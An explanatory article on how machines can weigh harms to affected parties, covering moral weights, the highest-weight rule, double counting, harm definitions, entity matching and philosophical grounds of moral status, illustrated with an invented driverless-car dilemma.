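# How machines can weigh the parties their decisions affect: several moral weights, the highest-weight rule and double counting

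## What does it mean for a machine to give a party moral weight?

Machine ethics is the study of how to build machines that act in morally acceptable ways towards people and other beings. Both computer scientists and moral philosophers work in the field, and in *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020) found 48 machines that researchers had built or had described in enough detail to build. Such a machine may have to choose between actions that would each leave somebody worse off. One way to choose is to estimate how much an action would harm each party, multiply each estimate by that party's moral weight, and add up the products. A party's moral weight is a number for how much harm to that party counts. If cyclists have a weight of 2 and drivers a weight of 1, a broken arm for one cyclist counts as much as a broken arm for each of two drivers.

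Matthias Scheutz, a computer scientist at Tufts University, argues that any everyday decision can become a dilemma in which whatever a robot does, including nothing, may harm someone. Evans, de Moura and colleagues (2023), in *Automated Driving Without Ethics*, imagine a coffee machine with one dose of sugar left, which could go to the thirsty customer at the machine or to someone with dangerously low blood sugar. The size of the harm seems enough to settle this case, since going without sugar is trivial for the customer and possibly grave for the other person. Moral weight matters when the size of the harm does not settle the choice, or when people think it should not be decisive, such as when two people face the same injury and one of them is a child.

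To say that a machine gives a party moral weight is to say that its program contains a number which changes how the machine treats that party. Evans and colleagues think that a machine that multiplies by such a number does not value anything. They argue that machines manipulate symbols whose meaning only programmers and users supply. Their example is another coffee machine, which serves young men but never old women. It discriminates even though it has no notion of age or sex. Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006), in *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, saw programs that advise people as a first step towards machines that follow ethical principles themselves, and thought that an ideal program might apply a utilitarian theory more strictly and impartially than a human being. The arithmetic is the same on either view. The disagreement matters more for responsibility, which Evans and colleagues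 place with the people who design, make and deploy the machine.

### Agents, patients and the list of those who count

A candidate action is one of the options the machine is choosing between. An affected party is any entity whose situation a candidate action would change, whether or not that entity counts morally. A lamp post that a car knocks down is an affected party, though hardly anyone thinks the car has wronged it.

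The parties that do count are moral patients, which are beings that someone can wrong, or whose interests count for their own sake. A moral agent is a being that others can hold to moral duties. Tolmeijer and colleagues cite a demanding definition by the philosopher Himma, on which a moral agent must be able to choose freely, deliberate about what it ought to do, and understand and apply moral rules correctly in the standard cases. Most adults are both agents and patients. Infants are patients but not agents, since they can do none of the things on Himma's list, but a person who carelessly drops an infant still wrongs it.

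Designers of ethical machines often use "agent" for both moral agents and moral patients. *Ethically Compliant Planning within Moral Communities* (Nashed, Svegliato and Zilberstein, 2021) uses the philosophical idea of a moral community, the set of entities whose welfare a decision-maker should take into account. These entities are moral patients, but the paper's formal definition calls them agents. *ApplE* (Aijaz, Mutharaju and Kumar, 2025), a formal vocabulary of applied ethics for software to reason with, defines an agent as anything capable of doing and receiving actions, and gives persons, companies, animals and governments as examples. It then separates "active agents", who act, from "passive agents", who receive the effects. Either usage is fine within its own system, but a programmer who reads "list of moral agents" with something like Himma's definition in mind would leave out every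 infant and every dog, along with some people with severe dementia.

A machine that weighs harms needs a list of moral patients, the individuals or kinds of being that count. A registry stores this list, together with the facts about them that the weighting rules use. A weighting rule gives a number to every party that meets some condition, such as being a child. Each rule has a ground, the feature or relation that its designers think justifies the number.

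Moral weight differs from moral status, the standing that makes a being a moral patient. Philosophers dispute who has moral status and whether it comes in degrees. A weight is only a factor in a calculation, and a designer can set it above 1 without holding any view about higher status. Someone who gives children a weight of 1.4 may believe that children and adults have the same standing but that children have more years to lose.

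### Five steps and a formula

The procedure that connects these terms has five steps. It is a general scheme, and its parts appear in different published systems.

1. List the candidate actions. "Do nothing" belongs among them, and *Towards an Ethics Calculator for Use by an AGI*, an amateur proposal for scoring decisions, includes it as an option. A vehicle that holds its course may also hit someone.
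2. Find the parties that each action would harm, and estimate how badly. *Deciding Machines* describes a method for part of this, "moral-scene assessment", in which a machine looks for the beings in a scene that may suffer and for the things that endanger them.
3. Match those parties to the registry. In the scheme of Nashed and colleagues, the system can store a model of each member of the moral community: the situations that the member could be in, and how good each of them is for that member.
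4. Assign weights. Evans and colleagues attach a "valence" to each road user's claim to safety, a weight that can vary with age group, gender or type of road user.
5. Compare the totals and choose.

An early program called JEREMY, by Anderson and colleagues, does some of this with simple arithmetic. The user enters each action and the name of each person it affects, then picks a rough level of pleasure or displeasure for that person and a rough likelihood. The program turns the levels into numbers from 2 (very pleasurable) to –2 (very displeasurable) and the likelihoods into 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2. It multiplies the two for each person, adds up the results, and recommends the action with the highest total. Suppose an action is very likely to displease Ann somewhat and somewhat likely to please Ben a great deal. Ann contributes –1 × 0.8 = –0.8 and Ben contributes 2 × 0.5 = 1.0, so the action's total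 is 0.2, which is slightly good.

JEREMY has no registry and no weights, because it implements a form of utilitarianism in which everyone affected counts equally. Giving Ann a weight of 1.5 would change her contribution to –1.2 and the total to –0.2, turning the action's small net benefit into a small net harm even though neither Ann's feelings nor Ben's had changed.

When all the options are harmful it is simpler to count harm alone and look for the lowest total. For an action *a* that affects parties 1 to *n*, the basic formula is:

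score(*a*) = *w*₁ × *h*₁(*a*) + *w*₂ × *h*₂(*a*) + … + *w*ₙ × *h*ₙ(*a*)

Here *w* is a party's moral weight and *h*(*a*) is the harm size, or how badly that party would fare under the action before weighting. Each product is a weighted harm, and the machine chooses the action with the lowest score. Evans and colleagues give essentially this formula as one of several rules that a driverless vehicle could follow when it predicts that every available action ends in a collision. Their *h* is an expected harm: the vehicle multiplies the harm in each possible outcome by that outcome's probability and adds the results. A one-in-ten chance of a harm of 5 counts as an expected harm of 0.5.

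Other formalisms are more general. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025) gives a "moral consideration" three parts: a function that extracts the morally relevant information from each change in the world, a function that combines this information with probabilities, and a way of ranking the results. Multiplying weight by harm is about the simplest calculation that fits this framework.

Only the ratios between the weights affect the formula's ranking, since doubling every weight doubles every score. With weights of 1.5 and 1.0, a harm of 2 to the first party counts the same as a harm of 3 to the second. The sum does not depend on how the weighted harm is distributed. One party with a weighted harm of 6 scores the same as six parties with a weighted harm of 1 each, which is one reason Evans and colleagues also set out rules that limit the largest harm or penalise unequal harms.

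### Where the value judgements enter

People set the formula's inputs by making three separate value judgements: which parties to list, what weight to give each one, and what counts as harm.

The developer decides which parties belong to the machine's moral community. For a vehicle that has to merge into another lane, Nashed and colleagues say that this community could reasonably include motorists, cyclists, pedestrians, construction workers and emergency vehicles, and perhaps businesses that depend on the road. For simplicity, their examples model only other motorists. Recent work includes a much wider range of parties. *MoralityGym* (2026), a set of tests for the moral behaviour of artificial agents, includes a ranking of harms to humans, animals, robots and the acting machine itself. *In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI* (2026) includes organisations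 and ecosystems among the possible victims.

Leaving a party off the list has the same effect on the score as giving it a weight of zero, but it is harder to notice because a critic reading the weights won't see a zero. Nashed and colleagues argue that developers are less likely to forget a stakeholder if they have to write down every one. Explicit lists require more work from engineers and more computation, which in some cases grows exponentially with the size of the community.

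Weights are the most visible of the three judgements. Evans and colleagues want the weights to follow what the public finds acceptable, but warn against letting them measure how popular a kind of person is. *Towards an Ethics Calculator for Use by an AGI* reports setting the relative weights by "feel" and checking whether the results looked right. A designer can also use an ordering instead of numbers. *MoralityGym* puts avoiding direct harm to humans first and avoiding harm to animals further down. Read as a strict order of priority, this implies that no amount of harm to animals could outweigh one direct harm to a person, which no finite weight can express.

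Choosing a harm measure is also a value judgement, though this is easy to overlook because the choice looks more technical than the other two. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) raises the questions of whether an insult, a lie or a trespass counts as harm under the instruction "minimize harm to humans", and how likely a harm has to be before a machine should take it into account. Without a probability threshold, nearly every action is possibly harmful and the machine could not act. Tolmeijer and colleagues add that even established measures of well-being can give different answers.

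Evans and colleagues compute the harm to a road user in a collision by multiplying the user's change in velocity by a constant for how vulnerable that kind of user is in that kind of crash. This is sensible for injuries such as broken bones, but it assigns zero harm to a blind woman who stands safely on the pavement while a car kills her guide dog, because her velocity doesn't change. Raising her moral weight would not change the result, since any weight times zero is zero.

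### A running example

In this example, a driverless vehicle can no longer avoid harming somebody. It can brake and injure its own passenger, swerve left and injure a child on a bicycle, or swerve right and injure a guide dog, which also deprives the dog's owner of its help. The numbers in the table and the rules are invented. The harm sizes share one arbitrary scale, and each harm is certain to follow from its action.

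| Candidate action | Affected party | Harm size | Weighting rules that fit the party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | Passenger | 4 | person 1.0; passenger 1.2 |
| Swerve left | Child on a bicycle | 3 | person 1.0; vulnerable road user 1.5; child 1.4 |
| Swerve right | Guide dog | 5 | sentient animal 0.3; assistance animal 0.8 |
| Swerve right | Dog's owner | 1 | person 1.0 |

Each rule rests on a reason that someone might defend. Evans and colleagues mention that a passenger may feel entitled to some partiality from a vehicle she owns or has rented. As examples of what a designer might build in, they give priority for child pedestrians and priority for the most vulnerable road user. One rule for the dog rests on its capacity to suffer, and the other on the work it does for a person. The owner has her own row because losing the dog harms her, whether or not the loss also harms the dog.

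The first four steps are nearly complete, but the fourth has a problem. The formula takes only one weight, *w*, for each party. Only one rule fits the owner, so her weight is clear. But two rules fit the passenger, two fit the dog and three fit the child, and nothing so far determines which number to use as *w* for each of them.

One answer is the highest-weight rule, which uses the largest weight that fits a party and ignores the rest. The child's weight is then 1.5, and the 1.4 she would get for being a child is ignored. The alternative is a combination rule, which lets more than one applicable weight affect the result, for example by adding or multiplying them. A combination rule uses more of the information in the table but risks double counting, which means letting one morally relevant fact affect the total more often than it should. The child's 1.5 and 1.4 may both partly reflect how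 easily a small body on a bicycle is harmed. If so, multiplying them would count the same fragility twice.

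## How does a machine find the parties an action would harm?

To turn its predictions into a list of harms, a machine has to compare how each party would fare under the action with some baseline, and record which parties fall below it and by how much. For example, a vehicle's software might predict that braking now will throw the passenger against her seat belt with a certain force. It then has to compare that outcome with the baseline to determine whether braking harms her. The machine also has to match the harmed parties to its registry, because the weighting rules apply to registry entries. Either step can go wrong before the machine applies any moral weights.

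### Worse off than what?

On the counterfactual comparative account, the most widely accepted philosophical definition of harm, an action harms someone if she would have been better off overall without it. This fits ordinary cases, but *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) discusses cases where the account implies too much harm or too little. In one, Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs but keeps them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, so the account implies that Batman harmed him, although most people would say Batman merely failed to do him a favour.

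In another of their cases, a military drone bombs a suspected rebel camp. The camp turns out to hold refugees, whom the rebels next door were about to kill. The refugees would have died anyway, so on the counterfactual account the drone harmed none of them. A machine that used this definition would leave all the dead off its list of harmed parties.

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, keep the counterfactual account but fix the action that the machine compares with, which they call the default action. It might be a placebo in a drug trial, or standard clinical practice when someone accuses a doctor of negligence. If an action has led to outcome *y*, its harm is

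harm = Σ P(*y\**) × max(0, U(*y\**) − U(*y*))

U measures how good an outcome is for the person. The sum runs over every outcome *y\** that the default action might have produced, and P(*y\**) is the probability of that outcome given what actually happened. The "max" drops cases where the default would have left the person worse off; a parallel formula counts these as benefits. The machine estimates harm before acting by averaging this result over the action's possible outcomes.

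Beckers and his co-authors fix a level of well-being instead, the default utility *d*. An action harms someone if she ends up below *d* and the action, compared with some alternative, caused her to end up lower. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, measure the amount as

harm = max(0, min(*d*, u(*o′*)) − u(*o*))

where u(*o*) is the utility of the actual outcome and u(*o′*) the utility of the outcome under the alternative. If several alternatives qualify, the largest result counts. Robin's default is life without new golf clubs, so he is not below it and the harm is zero. If he were Batman's caddy and had received new clubs every season, the default could include the clubs and keeping them would harm him. Withholding a tip harms a waiter in the United States, on this view, but perhaps not in a European country where nobody expects one. Beckers and colleagues see this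 flexibility as a strength because it shows where people disagree. It also means that somebody has to choose *d* before the machine can compute anything.

The refugees count as harmed because the definition of causation allows the machine to hold some facts fixed. The rebels did not kill the refugees, and if that fact is held fixed, the refugees live when the bomb is taken away. Richens and his co-authors have a version of their own definition that follows particular causal paths and can also handle such cases, but Beckers and colleagues object that it does not explain how to choose the paths.

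The two approaches give different results for a doctor who prescribes the recommended drug to a patient with a mild illness. The patient has a very rare allergic reaction, which is far worse than the illness. Suppose the patient's utility is 0.8 with the illness and 0.2 with the reaction (the numbers are invented). If the default action is to follow clinical guidelines, the doctor took it, so the harm is 0.2 − 0.2 = 0. With a default utility of 0.8, the harm is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. Beckers and colleagues think that the doctor clearly harmed the patient, though by accident. I think a default action is suited to judging whether someone did worse than accepted practice, but a list of affected parties has to include this patient.

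A default action also works badly with a score that counts only harm. If braking is the default for the vehicle in the running example, then braking harms nobody by definition, so it scores zero and is chosen whatever the weights are. Richens and colleagues avoid this because their machine maximises U − λ*h* rather than only minimising harm. Here U is utility, *h* is the harm, and λ sets how averse to harm the machine is. By design, a harm lowers this score twice, once through U and once through λ*h*. The running example uses a default utility instead of a default action, and measures each harm by how much worse the party would fare than if it were unhurt.

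Even with a fixed default, the list of candidate actions affects who can complain and about what. Beckers and colleagues describe a self-driving car that finds a stationary vehicle in its path and steers into the safety fence, injuring its driver, Bob. Bob's utility is 1 if he is unhurt, 0.5 if the car hits the fence and 0 if it hits the other vehicle. The manufacturer had given the car only two options, hitting the fence or doing nothing, and can argue that the harm to Bob was justified because the alternative was worse. Bob says that the car should have alerted him, and that he would have steered around the obstacle.

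Bob's example also shows that a formula for judging harm afterwards may be a poor guide to choosing an action beforehand. Under the formula, hitting the fence harms him by 0.5, because he would be unhurt without the fence if the other collision still did not happen. Doing nothing also harms him by 0.5, because he ends up at 0 when the best he could have had was 0.5, from hitting the fence. The two actions tie, although doing nothing leaves him much worse off. Measuring only the distance from the default gives 0.5 for hitting the fence and 1 for doing nothing, which is the right order for a machine that has to choose between them.

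### Uncertain and indirect harms

The choice of baseline matters even more when outcomes are uncertain. Richens and colleagues compare two treatments for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Of 100 patients, treatment 1 cures 60 and has no effect on the other 40, of whom 20 die. Treatment 2 cures 80 and kills 20. Both leave 80 patients alive, yet doctors systematically prefer treatment 1.

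With no treatment as the default action, treatment 1 harms nobody, because the 20 people who die would have died anyway. Treatment 2 harms 10 people, because half of the 20 who die would have recovered untreated. Beckers and colleagues instead compare all three options with one another, and find that treatment 1 harms 16 people and treatment 2 harms 20. Treatment 2 would have saved those 16, who are 80% of the people who die under treatment 1. Both accounts favour treatment 1, but it harms nobody under the first and 16 people under the second.

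A machine should also keep expected harms separate for each party. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* models a diabetic, Hal, who has lost his insulin and could take some from his neighbour Carla without permission. If he takes it, there is a 60% chance that both live, a 15% chance that only Hal dies, a 15% chance that only Carla dies and a 10% chance that both die. Each therefore has a 25% chance of dying. A death counts as a loss of 10, so the expected loss is 2.5 for each of them and 5 in total. If Hal waits two hours for his next delivery, he has only a 16% chance of surviving, so the expected loss is 8.4, all of it his. Taking the insulin has the lower total, but half of that loss falls on Carla, who faces no risk in the model if Hal waits. A machine that stored only the totals could not take this into account.

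When a risk is spread over many people, the list also has to contain each person's probability of harm, whatever rule a designer later chooses for comparing policies. Beckers and colleagues compare a policy that is certain to harm one person with one that gives each of *n* people a 1/*n* chance of the same harm. The expected harm is equal, but people find it more troubling to single out one victim.

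Indirect harms are harder to predict. A model of the collision will leave out the loss to the guide dog's owner unless somebody has recorded that she depends on the dog. Designers can look for such links in advance. *In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI* recommends starting from a known problem and identifying the types of harm it involves, then going back through the full list of harm types to see what is missing. Its example is an automated system that reduces students' control over their own education. The obvious harm is loss of individual control, and going back through the list adds breach of trust and unfair procedures. This method seems useful for people writing a registry, but not for a car that has half a second to act.

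### The moral community as a list of models

A machine that can measure harm must also identify the parties its actions could harm. Nashed and colleagues number the members of the moral community from 1 to *N* and write the stored model of each member as a pair (*S*, *V*), where *S* is the member's possible situations and *V* is their values. In their example, another car's situation includes its lane, its place in the queue and whether it is moving. The value of that situation depends on the car's expected wait before merging.

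They call a system inclusive if it has such a model for every member of the community, exclusive if it has none, and selective if it has one for only some members. An exclusive system can still follow moral rules. A rule such as "always tell the truth" limits the community without listing anyone, since it protects only those who can communicate. In the running example, a vehicle that recognised all four parties as members but had no model of the dog's owner would be selective.

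A machine is "inclusive" only relative to the community that its developer chose. If the community contains only motorists, a car that models each of them is inclusive even though it ignores every cyclist. Nashed and colleagues do not think that computer scientists can define the community alone. They want developers to meet the people affected and use local expertise, and they consider crowdsourced surveys too unspecific.

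Their experiments simulate two lanes of traffic merging into one. The community consists of the other vehicles within a certain distance, and every vehicle loses one point for each time step before it merges. The machine controls a car with right of way, which can let another car in or carry on. Without a moral constraint, it always carries on. The researchers then added one of three moral principles, each with a tolerance that sets how far the car may depart from it.

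| Principle | What the car must do, within the tolerance | Result as the tolerance rises |
|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism | Maximise the total expected value for all members | Always lets cars in below 1.8; depends on the situation up to 3.8; then always carries on |
| Golden Rule | Avoid lowering any member's expected value | Depends on the situation below 0.48; then always carries on |
| Veil of ignorance | Keep its own prospects close to those of members in matching situations, ignoring facts such as its lane | No solution below 1.5 to 1.78, depending on the facts ignored; then always carries on |

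Nashed and colleagues do not rank the principles, and they think finding no solution is sometimes useful. When they added a risk of accidents, the program found no solution under the Golden Rule at tolerances below 0.5. They would rather the program stop in such cases, so that engineers can reconsider the design, than produce an unsafe policy.

The utilitarian and Golden Rule cars use "impact functions", which give the probability that a change in the car's own situation will cause a particular change in another member's situation. In a further test, the researchers replaced these functions with uninformative guesses that treated every change as equally likely. Both cars then carried on at every tolerance and never let anyone in. The other drivers were still on the list, with their values intact, but the cars had no information about how their own actions affected them. To take a listed party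 into account, a machine must also be able to predict what its actions will do to that party.

These predictions are expensive. With *A* actions, *M* modelled members, *S* situations for the machine and *T* situations for each member, the Golden Rule takes up to about

3 × *A* × *M* × *S*² × *T*²

computations. Doubling the number of members doubles the cost, and doubling the detail of every member's model quadruples it. With two actions, four members and 100 situations each, this comes to 2.4 billion. Act utilitarianism needs about twice as many. The veil of ignorance uses no impact functions and needs only about 120,000 if the car ignores one fact about itself. In practice, all the policies at roughly this size took less than a second, because most changes are impossible and the program can skip them. The largest runs had 14 vehicles with more than 1,700 situations each.

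### Kinds, roles and classes of victim

A designer can avoid most of this burden by listing kinds of being instead of individuals. Rautenbach and Keet (2020) argue in *Toward equipping Artificial Moral Agents with multiple ethical theories* that a full record of everybody's moral views could take millions of data points, or gigabytes, per person. Their alternative, Genet, describes an ethical theory in a file of a few kilobytes. The file lists the kinds of being that count as moral patients, chosen from humans, other animals, nature and other sentient beings. It must list at least one kind, since otherwise nothing would matter morally and the machine could take any action.

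Which beings belong on the list is a separate dispute, but the choice determines whose harms the machine can count. In Genet, the standard files for utilitarianism, egoism and Kantianism list only humans, while the file for Christian divine command theory adds other animals and nature. A vehicle using the standard utilitarian file would ignore the guide dog's injuries and count only the owner's harm of 1. Being listed does not guarantee that a party's harms count. The egoism file lists humans as patients, but all its principles apply only to the person or organisation the machine reasons for.

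To describe particular events, which Genet does not do, a machine could use something like ApplE, a vocabulary by Aijaz and colleagues in which an "affects" link connects an action to each party it affects. The machine can also record each party's role in the event, and how severe, useful and long-lasting each consequence is. Many weighting rules depend on these roles, which are temporary, since a passenger becomes a pedestrian when she gets out.

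The 2026 harm taxonomy covers more kinds of victim than either. Its seven classes are individuals, groups, institutions, non-human life, natural systems, built and technological systems, and abstract things such as public trust. Individuals include the dead, whose reputations others can damage. The taxonomy also records how reversible a harm is and how long it lasts, and ranks environmental harm as the hardest to reverse and financial harm as the easiest. Reversibility and duration plausibly belong in the harm size, since a permanent injury is worse for the victim than one that heals.

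Broad classes make it easy to list somebody more than once. A nurse could appear as an individual, as one of a hospital's employees and as part of the hospital. If a machine adds up the harms to all three, it may count the same lost salary three times.

### Deciding whether two records describe one party

Entity matching is database engineers' term for working out whether two records describe the same thing. A vehicle constantly faces this problem because its camera and laser scanner report objects separately. A typical procedure has four steps.

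1. Select candidate records. Comparing every record with every other takes 4,950 comparisons for 100 records, so the software discards pairs that are obviously too far apart.
2. Compute a similarity score for each remaining pair. The score might depend 50% on position, 30% on size and 20% on movement.
3. Compare the score with a threshold.
4. Link the two records if the score reaches the threshold, and otherwise keep them as separate parties.

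Suppose the camera and the scanner have each picked up the guide dog. The two readings agree 0.9 on position, 0.8 on size and 0.5 on movement, which gives a score of 0.45 + 0.24 + 0.10 = 0.79. The dog and its owner walk close together at the same speed, so their readings are also similar, with 0.8 on position, 0.3 on size and 1.0 on movement, for a score of 0.69. A threshold of 0.75 correctly combines the two readings of the dog and keeps the dog separate from its owner. At 0.85 the vehicle counts two dogs, and at 0.65 it merges the dog with its owner. Raising the threshold prevents mergers but causes more duplicates, and real sensor readings may overlap so much that no threshold avoids both.

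The machine must then assign each party to a class in the registry, and it can make mistakes here too. The table shows how four mistakes affect the running example. Every person has a weight of 1.0 and every animal 0.3, which sets aside the problem of several weights for now.

| Error | Brake | Swerve left | Swerve right | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 | 3.0 | 2.5 | Right |
| The vehicle misses the child | 4.0 | 0 | 2.5 | Left |
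| It enters the dog twice | 4.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 | Left |
| It merges the dog into the owner's record | 4.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 | Right |
| It classifies the child as an animal | 4.0 | 0.9 | 2.5 | Left |

Three of the four errors make the vehicle hit the child. The duplicate does so even though the child's record is correct, because counting the dog twice adds 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 to the score for swerving right. The merger leaves the choice unchanged only by luck. If the merged record took its class from the owner and its harm size from the dog, swerving right would score 1.0 × 5 = 5.0 and the vehicle would hit the child.

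A duplicate record counts a party's harm twice, whichever weighting rule is used. If the party has harm size *h* and weight *w*, two identical records contribute *wh* + *wh* = 2*wh*. This holds whether *w* is the highest of the applicable weights, their sum or their product, because the rule weights each record separately.

The highest-weight rule can fail when duplicate records of the same party fit different rules. Suppose the camera's record of the dog fits only the rule for sentient animals (0.3), while the scanner detects a tag on the harness and creates a record that fits only the rule for assistance animals (0.8). The highest-weight rule should give the dog 0.8 × 5 = 4.0. But the machine applies it to each record separately and gets 0.3 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 5.5, the same result as adding the two weights. The machine therefore needs to remove duplicates before it applies any weights.

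### Parties that match nothing

Sometimes a party matches no entry in the registry. Suppose a dark shape that the vehicle cannot identify replaces the dog and owner on the right, with an estimated harm size of 5 if it is alive. If the vehicle gives the shape zero weight, swerving right scores 0, and the vehicle drives into something that may be a person. If it treats the shape as a person, swerving right scores 5.0, and the vehicle hits the child to avoid something that may be a bin bag.

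A less crude method is to average the possible weights by their probabilities. If the shape has a 10% chance of being a person, a 30% chance of being an animal and a 60% chance of being an object, its expected weight is 0.1 × 1.0 + 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.19, and its score is 0.95. The vehicle would still swerve right, but the unknown party now has some weight, and a greater chance that it was a person would change the decision. The probabilities may be unreliable for exactly the objects that are unfamiliar to the software, which is a reason to set the default somewhat higher than the average.

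Referring the case to a human is the most cautious option when there is time. Rautenbach and Keet's system already reports to the user when its principles conflict and it cannot reach a decision, and it could do the same for an unmatched party. In Bob's case, however, the car gives a driver 10 seconds to take over and the crash is 8 seconds away. A machine that must act this quickly needs a default weight, even if its designers would prefer that it ask a human.

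For some parties, the machine knows only how many people there are. If an action exposes 100 unidentified people to a 1% risk of a harm of 4 each, their expected harm is 100 × 0.01 × 4 = 4, the same as the passenger's harm from braking. A weighting rule can use the group's average weight. If a fifth of these people are children with a weight of 1.4 and the rest have a weight of 1.0, the average weight is 1.08 and the weighted harm is 4.32. The machine has to remove from the 100 anyone who also has her own record, or it will count her twice.

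A count of the people harmed can also hide unfairness. Beckers and colleagues imagine two policies that each harm 1,000 people in a population of 100,000. The victims of one are effectively random, while the victims of the other all come from a poor minority. A machine could tell the policies apart only if its records included group membership.

More detailed records mean less privacy. Nashed and colleagues point out that models of individuals allow more accurate decisions than general ones but need personal data. A registry of kinds can give a guide dog its weight because the dog wears a harness. A registry of individuals might store that a particular woman is blind, where she lives and which dog is hers. Genet allows a file to link to further information about the person it reasons for and her relationships, and in one example the link leads to a social media profile.

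A vehicle probably needs to identify only kinds of parties in most cases, and it can delete its temporary records of individuals once the danger has passed. A care robot that looks after one patient for years has more reason to keep a personal record. The taxonomy's harms include surveillance and the disclosure of medical information, so the people in a registry of individuals are affected parties even if the machine never has to choose between them.

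## Whose interests count, and do they count equally?

Whoever fills in a machine's registry has to decide which beings to include and whether equal harms to different beings count equally. These moral decisions can change what the vehicle in the running example does. Suppose every person has a weight of 1.0. If the guide dog also has a weight of 1.0, swerving right scores 5 + 1 = 6 and hitting the child scores 3, so the vehicle hits the child. If the dog has a weight of 0.3, swerving right scores only 2.5, so the vehicle hits the dog. The choice changes at a weight of 0.4.

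### Five grounds of moral status

A being has moral status if it matters morally for its own sake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status* distinguishes moral status from reasons to treat a being well for the sake of others. Kant thought people should avoid cruelty to animals because it could lead them to mistreat other people. That is a reason to be kind to dogs, but it does not give them moral status. The main grounds philosophers have proposed for moral status are sentience, rational agency, membership of the human species, social relations and being alive.

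Sentience is the capacity for experience, especially pleasure and pain. The argument for counting sentient beings is that a being that can suffer has something at stake in how others treat it, however little it understands. The philosopher Shelly Kagan, in his book *How to Count Animals, more or less* (2019), doubts that experience alone is enough for a being to count. He imagines a being that sees the colour blue but has no pleasure, pain or preferences. Brouwer and van der Deijl (2020), in *All Animals are Equal, but Some More than Others?*, reply that nobody could harm such a being, because nothing could change its welfare. A machine that counts only harms would therefore make the same decisions whether or not it considered this being.

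Rational agency is the capacity to set one's own ends by reasoning. Kant held that beings with this capacity have a dignity that others must respect, and that people may use all other beings merely as means. Agency helps explain wrongs that involve no harm. *Suffering and Moral Status* (McMahan 2021) describes a woman whose future would contain much more bad than good. Killing her painlessly might not harm her, but it would wrong her if she understands her prospects and still wants to live, and a score that only adds up harms would leave out that wrong.

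Kagan uses "agency" more broadly, for having preferences and acting on them, and thinks it gives a being moral standing even without sentience. On his view, turning off HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, forever would wrong it. Brouwer and van der Deijl object that a thermostat also has a goal of sorts and acts on it. They argue that if agency is only a matter of behaviour, thermostats and plants qualify, and if it requires really caring about something, it seems to require experience. They report Kagan's answer that HAL represents the world in a far more complex way than a thermostat does, but they doubt that anyone can draw a principled line between levels of complexity.

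Basing moral status on membership of the human species matches what most people believe, that every conscious human being has full moral status and most animals have less. The objection is that species membership depends on biological facts such as ancestry and DNA, and it is hard to see why these matter morally. Some philosophers therefore base status on membership of any species whose typical members can reason. McMahan tests this idea by imagining genetically enhanced "Superchimps". If they came to outnumber ordinary chimpanzees, the typical chimpanzee would be able to reason, and under this view every ordinary chimpanzee would gain a higher status without changing.

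Social relations, such as being somebody's child or belonging to a community, clearly create duties, since a parent owes her own child more than she owes a stranger's. But moral status is supposed to give everyone a reason to protect a being. On a purely relational view, a visiting Martian would have no reason to spare a human infant, because he has no family or community ties to it.

Being alive is the most inclusive of the five. A tree has a good of its own, in that drought damages it and rain helps it, and some environmental philosophers think this is enough for moral status. Their main difficulty is handling conflicts between living things. People cannot eat without destroying some of them, so a theory that gives them all equal status needs some other justification for putting one before another.

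The table applies each ground on its own to six kinds of party. "Severe cognitive disability" here excludes people who are permanently unconscious.

| Ground | Infants | People with severe cognitive disability | Fish | Ecosystems | Companies | Future people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentience | Yes | Yes | Probably | No | No | Once they exist |
| Rational agency | No | Often not | No | No | Arguably | Most, once they exist |
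| Human species | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | Once they exist |
| Social relations | To those related to them | To those related to them | Rarely | In some cultures | Possibly | Weakly |
| Being alive | Yes | Yes | Yes | Disputed | No | Once they exist |

Companies meet a behavioural definition of agency most easily, because they have aims and act on them. A designer can usually list their employees, owners and customers instead, since a loss that affects none of these people is hard to see as a harm to anybody. Ecosystems are harder to replace. A machine could count the animals and people that depend on a wetland, but someone who thinks the wetland has interests of its own will say the list is still incomplete.

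According to Lovering (2004), in *Mary Anne Warren on “Full” Moral Status*, the philosopher Mary Anne Warren held that only actual entities can have moral status. Future people do not exist yet, but this view need not permit a machine to store waste in a drum that will leak in 100 years. The victims will exist when the leak harms them, and it seems reasonable to weight the harm by the status they will have then. Comparing the options is harder if the decision also affects who is born. If the people harmed by the leak would never have existed under the alternative, the alternative would not have left them better off.

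### The argument from species overlap

Infants and people with severe cognitive disabilities are central to this debate because their mental capacities overlap with those of many animals. Critics of the usual ranking of humans above animals use this overlap in an argument with the following steps:

1. If every conscious human being has a higher status than every animal, some morally relevant feature explains the difference.
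2. All conscious human beings have that feature, and no animal has it.
3. Some conscious human beings lack every sophisticated mental capacity, such as reasoning or planning.
4. The simpler capacities that all conscious human beings share, such as feeling pain, also exist in many animals.
5. No other feature, including species membership, is both morally relevant and distributed in the right way.
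6. Therefore it is false that every conscious human being has a higher status than every animal.

The conclusion leaves open whether to raise the status of animals or lower that of some human beings. Most animal ethicists who use such arguments want to raise the status of animals.

One reply is that step 3 overlooks a relevant feature of infants, their potential. An infant will normally learn to reason and a cat won't. The philosopher Joel Feinberg objected that a potential president of the United States has no right to command the army. Defenders can answer that potential often matters in other ways, as when schools give extra lessons to musically gifted children. But the appeal to potential doesn't apply to people whose severe disability is permanent and who never had sophisticated capacities.

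Kagan tries to include people with severe impairments through what he calls modal personhood. He thinks such a human has a higher status now because she could have become a person in the full sense if her development had gone differently. Brouwer and van der Deijl note that this view may concede more to speciesism, the preference for one's own species as such, than most animal ethicists would like. It also makes a being's treatment depend on something that never happened to it.

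Another option is to reject step 2 and let different features give different people full status. Adults might have it because they can reason, and infants because they are human or somebody's children. This protects everyone whom most people want to protect, but it gives up a unified explanation. Each added feature also brings back the objection to basing status on it.

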